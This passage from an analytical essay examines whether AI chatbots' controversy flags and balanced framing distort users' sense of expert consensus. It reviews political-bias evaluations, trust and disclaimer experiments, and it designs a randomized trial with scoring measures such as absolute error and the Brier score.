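The risk is probably smaller in practice. Topics such as abortion and police reform are largely about values, so equal treatment is usually right. For explanations and analysis, the grading instructions also cover accuracy, so a good grader might rate "there is little research to support this, and here is why" as highly for helpfulness as a long list of studies. The risk is greatest for requests to evaluate the evidence for a claim, and it depends on how the grader handles them.

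The second score is more worrying as a target. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical account of the test, the grader rates each answer from 1 to 5. A 1 is a clear, confidently presented argument, and a 5 is an answer so full of hedges that its position is hard to make out. An answer counts as acknowledging opposing views if the grader thinks it probably deserves a 4 or a 5. An answer reporting that 93% of economists agree and 2% disagree, with a sentence on why, would probably rate low, while one that obscured the same conclusion with phrases like "however" and "some argue" would rate high.

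Anthropic treats even-handedness as its main measure and does not set a target for opposing views. But it presents a higher percentage on opposing views as a sign that a model considers counterarguments more often, so a reader could take 46% for a better result than 35%. A company that trained a model to raise this percentage would be training it to hedge, whatever the question. The table also suggests that this training would do little to make the model more even-handed, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on even-handedness and one of the two lowest on opposing views.

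Whether an answer that only flags controversy passes as even-handed can also depend on the grader. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers. It sometimes passed pairs in which one answer acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude failed those pairs. Such cases were a minority, since the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time.

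Anthropic's post also lists character traits the company has trained Claude on since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. That is sensible when discussing gun control, but when the parties disagree about a fact, the accurate answer can sound partisan, and the easiest way to avoid that is to present the fact as disputed. Another trait limits neutrality to complex issues on which reasonable people can disagree. The problem wouldn't arise if the model gave this trait priority, but the list doesn't rank the traits.

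OpenAI's test takes a somewhat different approach. Its prompts range from concrete factual questions to open discussions of values, as OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* explains. AiNews' *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5* lists five faults that the grader looks for:

- dismissing or belittling the user's view
- amplifying the user's political tone
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
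- focusing too heavily on one side when several legitimate perspectives exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The condition about legitimate perspectives is a useful safeguard because it means a firm answer about vaccines needn't count as bias. But the grader has to identify which perspectives are legitimate, the same judgement the assistant had to make when it wrote the answer. If both models treat public argument as evidence of a real dispute, the grader will approve the assistant's false balance.

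Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. GPT-5 stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Uneven coverage was one of the three most common forms of the remaining bias. Some of that unevenness could be accurate weighting that the grader mistook for bias, but a single total doesn't show how much.

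Neither company's measures penalize giving a weak position too much room. A developer who tuned a model on these tests alone would find many answers that were too one-sided and very few that were too balanced. That creates an incentive towards false balance on factual questions, although the scores can't show whether it has had that effect. A simple safeguard would be to test the same models on settled questions with political overtones, such as whether humans are warming the climate, and mark them down for treating the opposing view as comparable.

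Users' preferences may add to the pressure. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the resulting answers. That is a good reason to be neutral in disputes about values, but on a settled factual question the most trusted answer may not be the most accurate.

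### A balanced chatbot that users liked

The gap between what users like and what informs them also affects the closest test of a two-sided chatbot, *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a program called Infobot that offered eight headlines about climate change in random order. Four led to mainstream articles and four to "alternative" ones, of which two alleged a secret plot by powerful people and two opposed climate alarmism. Users picked at least four headlines and read a short summary of each article. Infobot worked like a menu and did not generate answers as ChatGPT does.

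Infobot's format created a false balance because it didn't show how much support each side had. Dubey and colleagues wanted to know whether people would accept such a chatbot, particularly people who believe conspiracy theories and might distrust anything that contradicts them.

Two studies analysed only people who scored low or high on a scale of conspiracy beliefs. The first measured conspiracy beliefs in general and included 177 Americans, 93 with low scores and 84 with high scores. The second measured conspiracy beliefs about climate change and included 58 people, 35 with low scores and 23 with high scores. Participants in both studies rated Infobot on seven-point scales.

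| Average rating (1 to 7) | Low conspiracy beliefs | High conspiracy beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first study | 4.39 | 5.48 |
| Intention to use such a chatbot, first study | 4.05 | 5.86 |
| Trust, second study | 4.54 | 5.54 |
| Intention to use such a chatbot, second study | 4.91 | 6.09 |

Both groups viewed Infobot favourably on average, and those with strong conspiracy beliefs viewed it more favourably, although Dubey and colleagues had originally predicted the opposite. They suggest that these people feel mainstream media leave out their views and so welcome a source that includes them. This is plausible, but it makes the result less encouraging, since people who reject the scientific consensus may have liked Infobot partly because it gave their position half the space.

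The ratings are also hard to interpret because the study had no comparison chatbot. Participants might have been just as positive about a chatbot that offered seven mainstream articles and one alternative article, or one that showed which view most scientists held. Participants had also read beforehand that such chatbots present a balanced selection of news and that the wide range of articles is an advantage, which may have raised the ratings.

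Dubey and colleagues did not ask participants what share of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, so the studies don't show how Infobot affected perceived consensus. In the first study, they asked participants whether humans had caused global warming, but only once, after they had used the chatbot. Without an earlier answer or a comparison group, the study can't show whether their beliefs changed. Dubey and colleagues conclude that balanced chatbots are a promising way to reduce polarisation, but they didn't measure polarisation.

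Participants' reading behavior is a further reason for caution. In the first study, people with high and low conspiracy beliefs chose similar mixtures of articles, and overall they opened more mainstream articles (395) than alternative ones (315). However, those with high conspiracy beliefs spent less time on three of the four mainstream articles, including one that they read for about 13 seconds on average, compared with about 30 seconds for the other group. They may have skimmed articles because they disagreed with them or found them less interesting. They also spent less time on one of the alternative articles, so disagreement can't fully explain the difference.

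The experiments on two-sided news articles are therefore still the better guide to how Infobot's format would affect users' beliefs. Dixon and Clarke's readers became less certain that vaccines don't cause autism after reading claims on both sides, and a menu of opposing climate articles would probably have a similar effect. Such a chatbot could still be useful on an open question. An equal mixture of articles would then roughly match the state of opinion, and people who distrust the mainstream media might be willing to read it.

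### Disclaimers about the chatbot

Many chatbots carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. In October 2023, researchers in Germany tested a more specific notice on 508 adults. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a conversation on the subject between a user and a fictional chatbot. The information in the conversation was correct. Some participants also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

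The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's trust was far more closely related to their existing attitudes to chatbots than to the disclaimer.

Inattention does not seem to explain the result, which did not change substantially when the analysis left out the 55% of participants who failed a question checking whether they remembered being told about the data sources. The disclaimer may have been too general. Like a stock caveat, it gave readers no reason to doubt any particular sentence about sunscreen.

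Few people have strong views about nanoparticles, and the participants read someone else's conversation instead of asking their own questions. A disclaimer might matter more on a topic they cared about. Its lack of effect did no harm in this case, because the information was accurate and finding it less credible would have left users worse informed.

### Warnings of political bias

A warning can have a much larger effect if it gives users reason to think the assistant is against them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control brings the benefits its supporters claim, that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits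 shrink national wealth. Each then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful.

Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. A second read that AI models can have biases in no particular direction and that AI companies try to correct them. The other two groups read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the political party they opposed. One of these two saw a stronger version, which also described the possible political ties of Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

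Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points among people who saw no warning, 0.93 among those who saw the lighter warning of party bias and 0.86 among those who saw the stronger one. The stronger warning cut persuasion by 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. It also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned the belief from 34.4% to 22.1%. Both warnings of party bias reduced persuasion significantly more than the general note about bias did.

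The true reduction may be somewhat larger than 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people because they had just agreed with a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have given a lower rating the second time even without a conversation. If this accounted for 0.2 points of the fall in each group, the conversation itself would have moved people by 1.0 points without a warning and 0.66 with the stronger one, a reduction of 34%. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show how large this correction should be.

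Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, and it was not noticeably weaker among people who already trusted AI. The warning also made participants slightly less trusting of chatbots in general and less willing to use one again to challenge their opinions.

This warning was about the source of an answer, whereas a controversy flag is about the claim. Telling users that ChatGPT leans towards the other party gives them the same reason to doubt its answer on tax cuts, where economists largely agree, as on the minimum wage, where they don't. On the six questions in this experiment, the warning left people further from expert opinion. A good flag would bring them closer to it on those questions by telling them how few economists share their belief.

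A user who thinks an assistant is politically hostile may reject its statement that 93% of economists agree, perhaps dismissing the figure as propaganda. If so, a reputation for fairness would make accurate flags more effective, which is a better reason to be even-handed on value questions than users' preferences are. This argument doesn't justify false balance on factual questions, because the assistant would then be keeping users' trust by withholding the information that trust was supposed to help it convey.

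None of these three experiments varied whether the AI flagged controversy. The claim that people perceive less consensus on a settled question when an AI answer says "experts disagree" is therefore still supported mainly by experiments with news articles and written comments.

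## How to measure whether a flag made users more accurate

To find out whether a controversy flag helps, researchers have to show people AI answers that differ only in the flag, then check those people's beliefs against experts' beliefs. Experiments so far have instead varied news articles, hedges, disclaimers and warnings of bias. A direct trial would not be hard to run, and earlier studies already contain most of its parts.

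### Designing the trial

Researchers would randomly assign each user to one of four groups. The first would read answers with no flag, and the second would read the same answers with "experts disagree" added. The third would read answers that give two sides equal space. The fourth would read a weighted account, which states the best-supported conclusion, how expert opinion is divided, and what the dispute is about. Each user should see only one style, because someone who sees flags on some answers may take a missing flag as a sign that experts agree.

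About half the questions should be settled among experts and half should divide them, and each needs a good poll of the relevant experts. The carbon tax and the minimum wage could be the first two topics. Twenty or more questions would be safer than the four statements in Koehler's economics study, where one odd statement could have affected the result. Some of the settled questions should be about claims that nearly all experts reject, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. Otherwise users could do well on the settled half by always guessing that most experts accept the claim.

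The simplest trial uses answers written in advance, because if a chatbot writes them live, people in the same group will read different things. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) illustrates this with two people whom researchers assign to an uncivil conversation with a chatbot, one a therapist aged 40 and the other an internet troll aged 22. Random assignment identifies the effect of being put in that group, but not the effect of what the chatbot then wrote, since that depends partly on the user. In a trial of flags, a sceptical user might argue with the chatbot and get more caveats as a result. Comparing users who got many caveats with users who got few would then confuse the effect of caveats with the effect of scepticism.

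Live conversations still need testing because they can have larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o moved UK adults' political opinions 41% further than a single written message did. A sensible plan would be to test fixed answers first, then repeat the most promising wording in live conversations, comparing participants by the group they were originally assigned to.

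### What to ask users

After each answer, users would estimate what percentage of experts accept the claim and how likely it is to be true. They would then make a decision, preferably one that puts a little of their money or time at stake. For example, they could choose whether to bet some of their payment on the claim right away or spend a minute reading more sources first. Reading first is wiser when experts are divided, but mostly a waste of time when the question is settled.

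Asking the same questions before the answer shows how far each user moved. Wu and colleagues did this with a slider from 0 to 100 and defined a measure called *belief shift*:

belief shift = *a* × (belief after − belief before)

Here *a* is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it, so a positive number means the user moved towards the AI. In a trial of flags, movement towards the truth matters more:

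improvement = |estimate before − true share| − |estimate after − true share|

The vertical bars denote absolute value, so only the size of the difference counts. On the minimum wage, where the true share is 38%, a user who moves from 70% to 50% cuts their error from 32 points to 12, an improvement of 20 points. Wu and colleagues also stopped participants from leaving the slider at 50, so that everyone took a side. A trial of flags has to allow 50%, because it may be close to the best answer on a divided question.

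In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) measured how far people's ratings moved towards the truth. Their 1,265 participants rated true and false political statements on a five-point scale, read three responses and could then change their ratings. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the other group, an AI model that had the correct answer wrote one of the three. People who saw the AI's response moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, and people who didn't moved 0.10. Without the control group, the researchers would have attributed the whole 0.35 to the AI.

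The first round of questions can change the results. In the second advert experiment on the climate consensus, guessing the level of agreement beforehand raised people's later estimates by about 7 points. Researchers could let half the users in each group skip the first round, then check whether answering it made a difference.

*Just the Facts* (2026) raises a related concern about experiments in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Participants in those experiments described their belief and the evidence for it before rating a summary written by the AI, so part of the apparent effect might have come from how the researchers measured belief. The new experiments varied when participants gave the rating and how specific the summary was, and added a control conversation. A trial of flags can avoid most of this problem by wording each claim the same way for everyone.

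The researchers should repeat the questions a few weeks later, without showing the answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that conversations with AI can have lasting effects on attitudes, but it studied deliberate persuasion, and the effect of a flag may fade faster. A user might remember that "experts disagree" and forget the 93%, or remember the figure and forget which claim it was about. The researchers should also add questions on a few new topics. If people who saw bare flags now give lower estimates for everything, the flags have changed their view of experts in general.

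### Scoring estimates of expert opinion

Let *e* be a user's estimate for a question, *t* the true share of experts who accept the claim and *N* the number of questions. Four measures are useful:

- signed error = *e* − *t*
- mean absolute error = (1/*N*) × the sum of |*e* − *t*| over all questions
- gap = the average *e* on high-consensus questions minus the average *e* on divided ones
- standardised difference = the average *z* on high-consensus questions minus the average *z* on divided ones, where *z* = (*e* − the user's own average) ÷ the user's own standard deviation

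For simplicity, the gap and the standardised difference here cover only claims that most experts accept. If most experts reject a claim, researchers can reverse its wording and subtract the estimate from 100, as long as they count undecided experts separately.

Signed error shows whether users guess too high or too low, but errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. Mean absolute error avoids this but doesn't show the direction. Discrimination is the gap, in percentage points, between users' average belief in true claims and their average belief in false ones.

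Koehler used the standardised difference for his film studies because people use scales differently. One person may spread ten estimates between 40 and 60 while another spreads them between 10 and 90, but both get the same score if the pattern is the same. This helps compare how well people sort questions, but it also gives the highest possible score to someone who guesses 52% for every settled question and 50% for every divided one. With only one question of each kind, everyone who puts them in the right order scores the same.

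Koehler therefore also calculated how far each estimate was from the film's actual score. In the third film study, readers of conflicting reviews discriminated clearly less well than the control group, but the groups' absolute errors did not differ significantly. A trial of flags should report both discrimination and absolute error, since either can change without the other.

### A worked example

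The figures below are invented. They cover one settled question, on which 93% of experts agree, and one divided question, on which 38% do. Everyone in a group gives the same estimate. To keep the table short, it omits the group that reads two equal sides.

| | Estimate, settled (true: 93%) | Estimate, divided (true: 38%) | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Gap (true: 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
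| No flag | 88% | 70% | +13.5 | 18.5 | 18 |
| Bare flag | 65% | 50% | −8 | 20 | 15 |
| Weighted account | 90% | 42% | +0.5 | 3.5 | 48 |

Without a flag, users are 5 points too low on the settled question and 32 too high on the divided one. The bare flag lowers both estimates, which reduces the error on the divided question to 12 points but increases it on the settled question to 28. Measured by absolute error or by the gap, the bare flag did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the mean signed error closer to zero, from 13.5 points away to 8.

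That verdict depends on the mixture of questions. If *s* is the share of users' questions that are settled, the average error is:

- no flag: 5*s* + 32(1 − *s*) = 32 − 27*s*
- bare flag: 28*s* + 12(1 − *s*) = 12 + 16*s*

A bare flag leaves users with a smaller error than no flag when 12 + 16*s* < 32 − 27*s*, where *s* is the share of questions that are settled. That means *s* must be below 20/43, or about 47%. If 70% of questions are settled, as in the earlier example of a hundred questions, users would be off by 13.1 points without a flag and 23.2 with a bare one. If 30% are settled, they would be off by 23.9 points without a flag and 16.8 with a bare one. The weighted account is off by 3 to 4 points whatever the share of settled questions.

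A trial with equal numbers of settled and divided questions therefore can't show by itself which style would work better in practice. The developer also needs to know what share of users' questions are settled, and could estimate this from a sample of real conversations. Researchers can then reweight the trial's results to match that share. They can also give more weight to errors that do more harm. If a point of error on a settled question does twice as much harm as a point on a divided one, the bare flag is better than no flag only when fewer than about 30% of questions are settled.

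### Scoring beliefs about the claims

Estimates of expert opinion show only whether users know what experts think. To score their beliefs about the claims themselves, researchers need claims whose answers they know. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the probability a user gives (*p*) and the outcome (*o*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false):

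Brier score = (1/*N*) × the sum of (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Users get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, so researchers can base a bonus on the score without encouraging people to exaggerate.

To see why a score is good or bad, researchers can group the claims by the probability the user gave them and split the score into three parts:

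Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration = the average of (*p* − the share of claims in the group that are true)²
- resolution = the average of (the share true in the group − the share true overall)²
- uncertainty = the share true overall × (1 − the share true overall)

Both averages give larger groups more weight. The calibration part is a penalty, so zero is perfect. Resolution improves the score of a user who separates claims that are likely to be true from claims that aren't. Uncertainty depends only on the claims, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same set.

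Suppose a user assigns a 90% probability to each of ten claims, of which eight are true, and 30% to each of ten others, of which two are true. Both estimates are off by 10 percentage points, so the calibration penalty is 0.1² = 0.01. Half of all the claims are true, and the share of true claims in each group differs from that by 30 points, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

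Now suppose that bare flags make the same user more cautious, so that the 90% answers become 60% and the 30% answers become 40%. The user still separates the claims equally well, so resolution stays at 0.09. But the calibration penalty rises to 0.04 and the Brier score to 0.20, which means the user has become less accurate. Calibration alone is a poor target for a flag, because someone who answered 50% to everything would be perfectly calibrated on these claims but have no resolution.

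The Brier score doesn't work for a question that nobody has answered yet, such as the effect of the minimum wage. Researchers could partly solve this by using questions that are open now but will soon have answers, such as whether a large medical trial due to report next year will find a benefit. For other open questions, researchers can check only whether users know that experts are divided and whether users are less sure of their own views than they are on settled questions.

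### How many users the trial needs

The number of users depends on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For a comparison of two groups, with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, the approximate formula is:

users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.3, about the size found in Koehler's first film study, takes about 175 users per group, or 700 for the four groups. Detecting *d* = 0.2 takes about 393 per group, or 1,572 altogether, and in general halving the effect size quadruples the number of users needed.

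Several things can increase the number of users a study needs. Comparing each of the three flag styles with no flag takes three tests, and a simple correction for multiple tests raises the group sizes to about 233 and 524. If a third of users don't return for the later questions, a study has to start with about 263 users per group to end with 175. Detecting a difference of *d* = 0.3 in the flag's effect between two equal halves of the sample, such as people who trust scientists and people who don't, would take about 700 users per group.

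Asking each user several questions makes the estimates more precise, but researchers can't treat every answer as independent evidence, because some users guess high on everything and some questions attract high guesses from everyone. Wu and colleagues handled this with a statistical model that gave each participant and each claim its own baseline. They also chose their sample size by simulation. They fitted the model to a pilot study of 57 people, added the effects they hoped to detect, and generated artificial data for samples of 100 to 500 people. They found that about 300 were enough. The same method would suit a trial of flags, for which the simple formula is only a starting point.

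Researchers should decide in advance whom to exclude, and should never exclude people for doing badly on the outcome measure, because that can remove the users a flag has confused. Koehler excluded poor performers in the film studies, and Wu and colleagues dropped ten people who got fewer than half of the fact-checking questions right.

### What users think a model knows

The closest existing studies of AI answers measure whether users can tell when a model is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from one of three models, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and did not show to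 participants.

Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC). If every right answer is paired with every wrong answer, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
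| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but their explanations conveyed very little of that confidence to users. Users were also worse calibrated than the models and generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration with expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. It ignores the direction of the gap, so researchers also need a measure that shows whether users were too confident or too cautious.

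Further experiments varied the wording and length of the explanations. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered users' confidence, as it should. Longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a trial of flags, a weighted account is longer than a bare flag, so the extra length alone might make the answer more convincing. To control for this, researchers could make all the answers the same length, or add a group that reads the bare flag with harmless padding.

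Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. With these responses, users were better calibrated and discriminated better, but their answers to the questions were no more accurate. Most knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model, and they chose its answer 82% of the time. Similarly, a patient who learns from a flag that surgeons are divided may understand the situation better and still have no good way to choose. A trial that measured only decisions could miss that improvement in understanding.

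The same comparison could show where a flag goes wrong. If the model's own estimates of expert agreement separate settled questions from divided ones well, but users' estimates after reading its answers do not, the wording would be at fault. If the model's estimates are poor too, better wording won't help much. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85. Those figures are for older models and for the correctness of answers, so researchers would need to test separately how well current models distinguish settled questions from divided ones.

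Newer studies suggest that AI can make people more accurate but still leave them overconfident. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who were 100% confident averaged about 45% accuracy with a language model and 35% without one, so the model improved their calibration but left them badly overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI assistance raised people's performance by about 3 points, but they overestimated their performance by about 4.

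In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), raters' average confidence in their wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90 when they had the fullest AI-written explanations. Yet their confidence also tracked their accuracy slightly better. Reporting only one of these results would give a misleading picture of the explanations.

A trial of flags should also ask users separately how confident they are in the AI and in their own final answers, as Villavicencio and colleagues did, because a flag could make users less sure of their own conclusions without changing how much they trust the assistant.

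*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a reason to score flagged and unflagged answers separately. When the researchers put hedges on exactly the turns of a joint task that were wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. When an automatic measure of uncertainty placed the hedges instead, it missed some errors, and acceptance of those errors rose from 56% to 62%. This increase may be chance, but we would expect it if people took the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

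### How the measurement can mislead

Dogmatic answers score well on a test made up only of settled questions. If an assistant ended every answer with "nearly all experts agree" and users guessed 95% each time, they would be off by 2 points on the settled question in the worked example, compared with 3 for the weighted account. With the divided question included, their average error would be 29.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the weighted account. A test made up only of divided questions has the opposite fault and favours the bare flag. In Wu and colleagues' fact-checking task, the AI was always right, so any wording that made people believe it more also made them more accurate.

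People become more overconfident as questions get harder, so a trial with unusually hard questions will make its users look more overconfident than they are in everyday use. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in models, which reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The comparison between groups is still fair if they all get the same questions.

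Another mistake is to treat trust as a measure of accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the hedge "I'm not sure, but..." made users more accurate but lowered their trust, so a company that measured only trust would have removed it. Trust and accuracy sometimes rise together, but researchers can know this only if they measure both. In Proma and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw the AI's response moved towards the truth and also felt better informed.

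The weighted account also has an unfair advantage on one outcome because it gives users the percentage that the researchers then ask for. A good score may show only that people can repeat a number they have just read. The delayed questions and the users' own probabilities and decisions help with this problem. Researchers could also ask users to explain what the experts disagree about, since repeating "93%" would not answer that question.

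#### Models in place of people

Grading answers with a language model is faster and cheaper than recruiting hundreds of people, but a model can check only whether an answer contains a weight-of-evidence statement, not what a reader will conclude from it. It may also give flagged answers lower scores. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the models it tested were biased against answers containing phrases of certainty or doubt, and more strongly against doubt, even though the phrases did not affect whether the answer was correct. Graders can also miss real differences. The 0-to-3 scale in Cheon's audit was too coarse to register changes that simple counts of phrases picked up.

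Another shortcut is to have models stand in for users. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, took an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with an AI credibility label and some without, and had three models imitate each participant. The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 16.8% for a small Llama model. A developer who relied on the Llama model would have overestimated the label's share of the variation more than fiftyfold.

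*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison covering 156 published studies. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But where people had shown no significant effect, models produced one in up to 83% of cases, depending on the model. This is a serious problem for testing flags on models, because a developer needs to know which wordings make no difference.

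Simulated users can still help choose what to test on people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models interpret probability words fairly closely to human norms, with "possible" the most variable. A model could therefore screen fifty wordings of a flag and discard the most ambiguous. Simulating how a flag changes people's beliefs is much harder than interpreting its wording as they do, so the final comparison needs real users.

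Hullman and colleagues favour combining people's answers with a model's predictions. In a simple version, researchers collect answers from some people and have a model predict the answers of those people and many more. If the model's predictions average 60% over the large sample but are on average 5 points too low for the people who answered, the corrected estimate is 65%. The correction removes the model's average bias if the people who answered are representative of the rest. How much precision it adds depends on how well the model predicts individuals.

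#### Users who move in opposite directions

An average can hide groups that move apart, as supporters and opponents of vaccines did after reading about disagreement over vaccine safety. It can also understate users' errors. If half a group guesses 76% on the settled question and half guesses 100%, their average of 88% is only 5 points from the truth, but users are off by 12 points on average. Researchers should therefore calculate each person's error before averaging.

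Wu and colleagues found that 19.3% of responses moved away from the AI's position, but some participants had misread the answer. The figure fell to 12.2% when the researchers measured movement against the position participants thought the AI had taken. A trial of flags needs a similar check, in which users say whether the answer presented the question as settled or divided. Without it, researchers can't tell a user who misunderstood the flag from one who understood and rejected it.

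Language is another reason to look at groups separately. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked speakers of seven languages how confident an AI seemed when it used various hedges. Readers gave a range for each hedge, and the average width was 22 to 29 percentage points, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read the most doubtful phrases as more confident than the others did, while Japanese speakers read the most confident phrases as less confident.

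Each language had only seven to ten readers, and a model wrote the phrases, so some of the differences may come from the phrases themselves. But a flag that works in English could still mislead in translation, so it is worth testing in each major language.

#### Polls as the standard of truth

Researchers check users' estimates of expert agreement against a poll, and polls can be wrong. Koehler calculated his percentages without the panel members who had no opinion or didn't respond, which makes sense for his purpose but can change the figure a lot. Suppose 30 of 50 experts agree with a claim, 5 disagree and 15 have no opinion. Agreement is 86% among those with a view and 60% among all 50. A user who guesses 65% is therefore off by 21 points if researchers use the first figure and by 5 if they use the second.

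Small panels add more uncertainty. If about forty economists were a random sample of their profession, a result of 38% would have a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. But the organisers chose them from leading universities, so the true error could be larger. If one flag's users come 3 points closer to such a figure than another's, that is little evidence that the flag is better.

One remedy is to ask about the poll itself ("What percentage of the economists on this panel agreed?"), which has an exact answer but is less interesting. Another is to count any estimate within the poll's margin of error as correct, and to repeat the analysis with different ways of treating experts who had no opinion. If the ranking of the four styles changes, the trial doesn't show which is best.

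Polls also go out of date, and experts are sometimes wrong. In 2005, a trial that scored parents against paediatricians' advice on peanuts would have wrongly marked down those who doubted it. This is another reason to include claims whose answers are known independently of expert opinion, so that researchers can check whether a flag that brings users closer to expert opinion also brings them closer to the truth.
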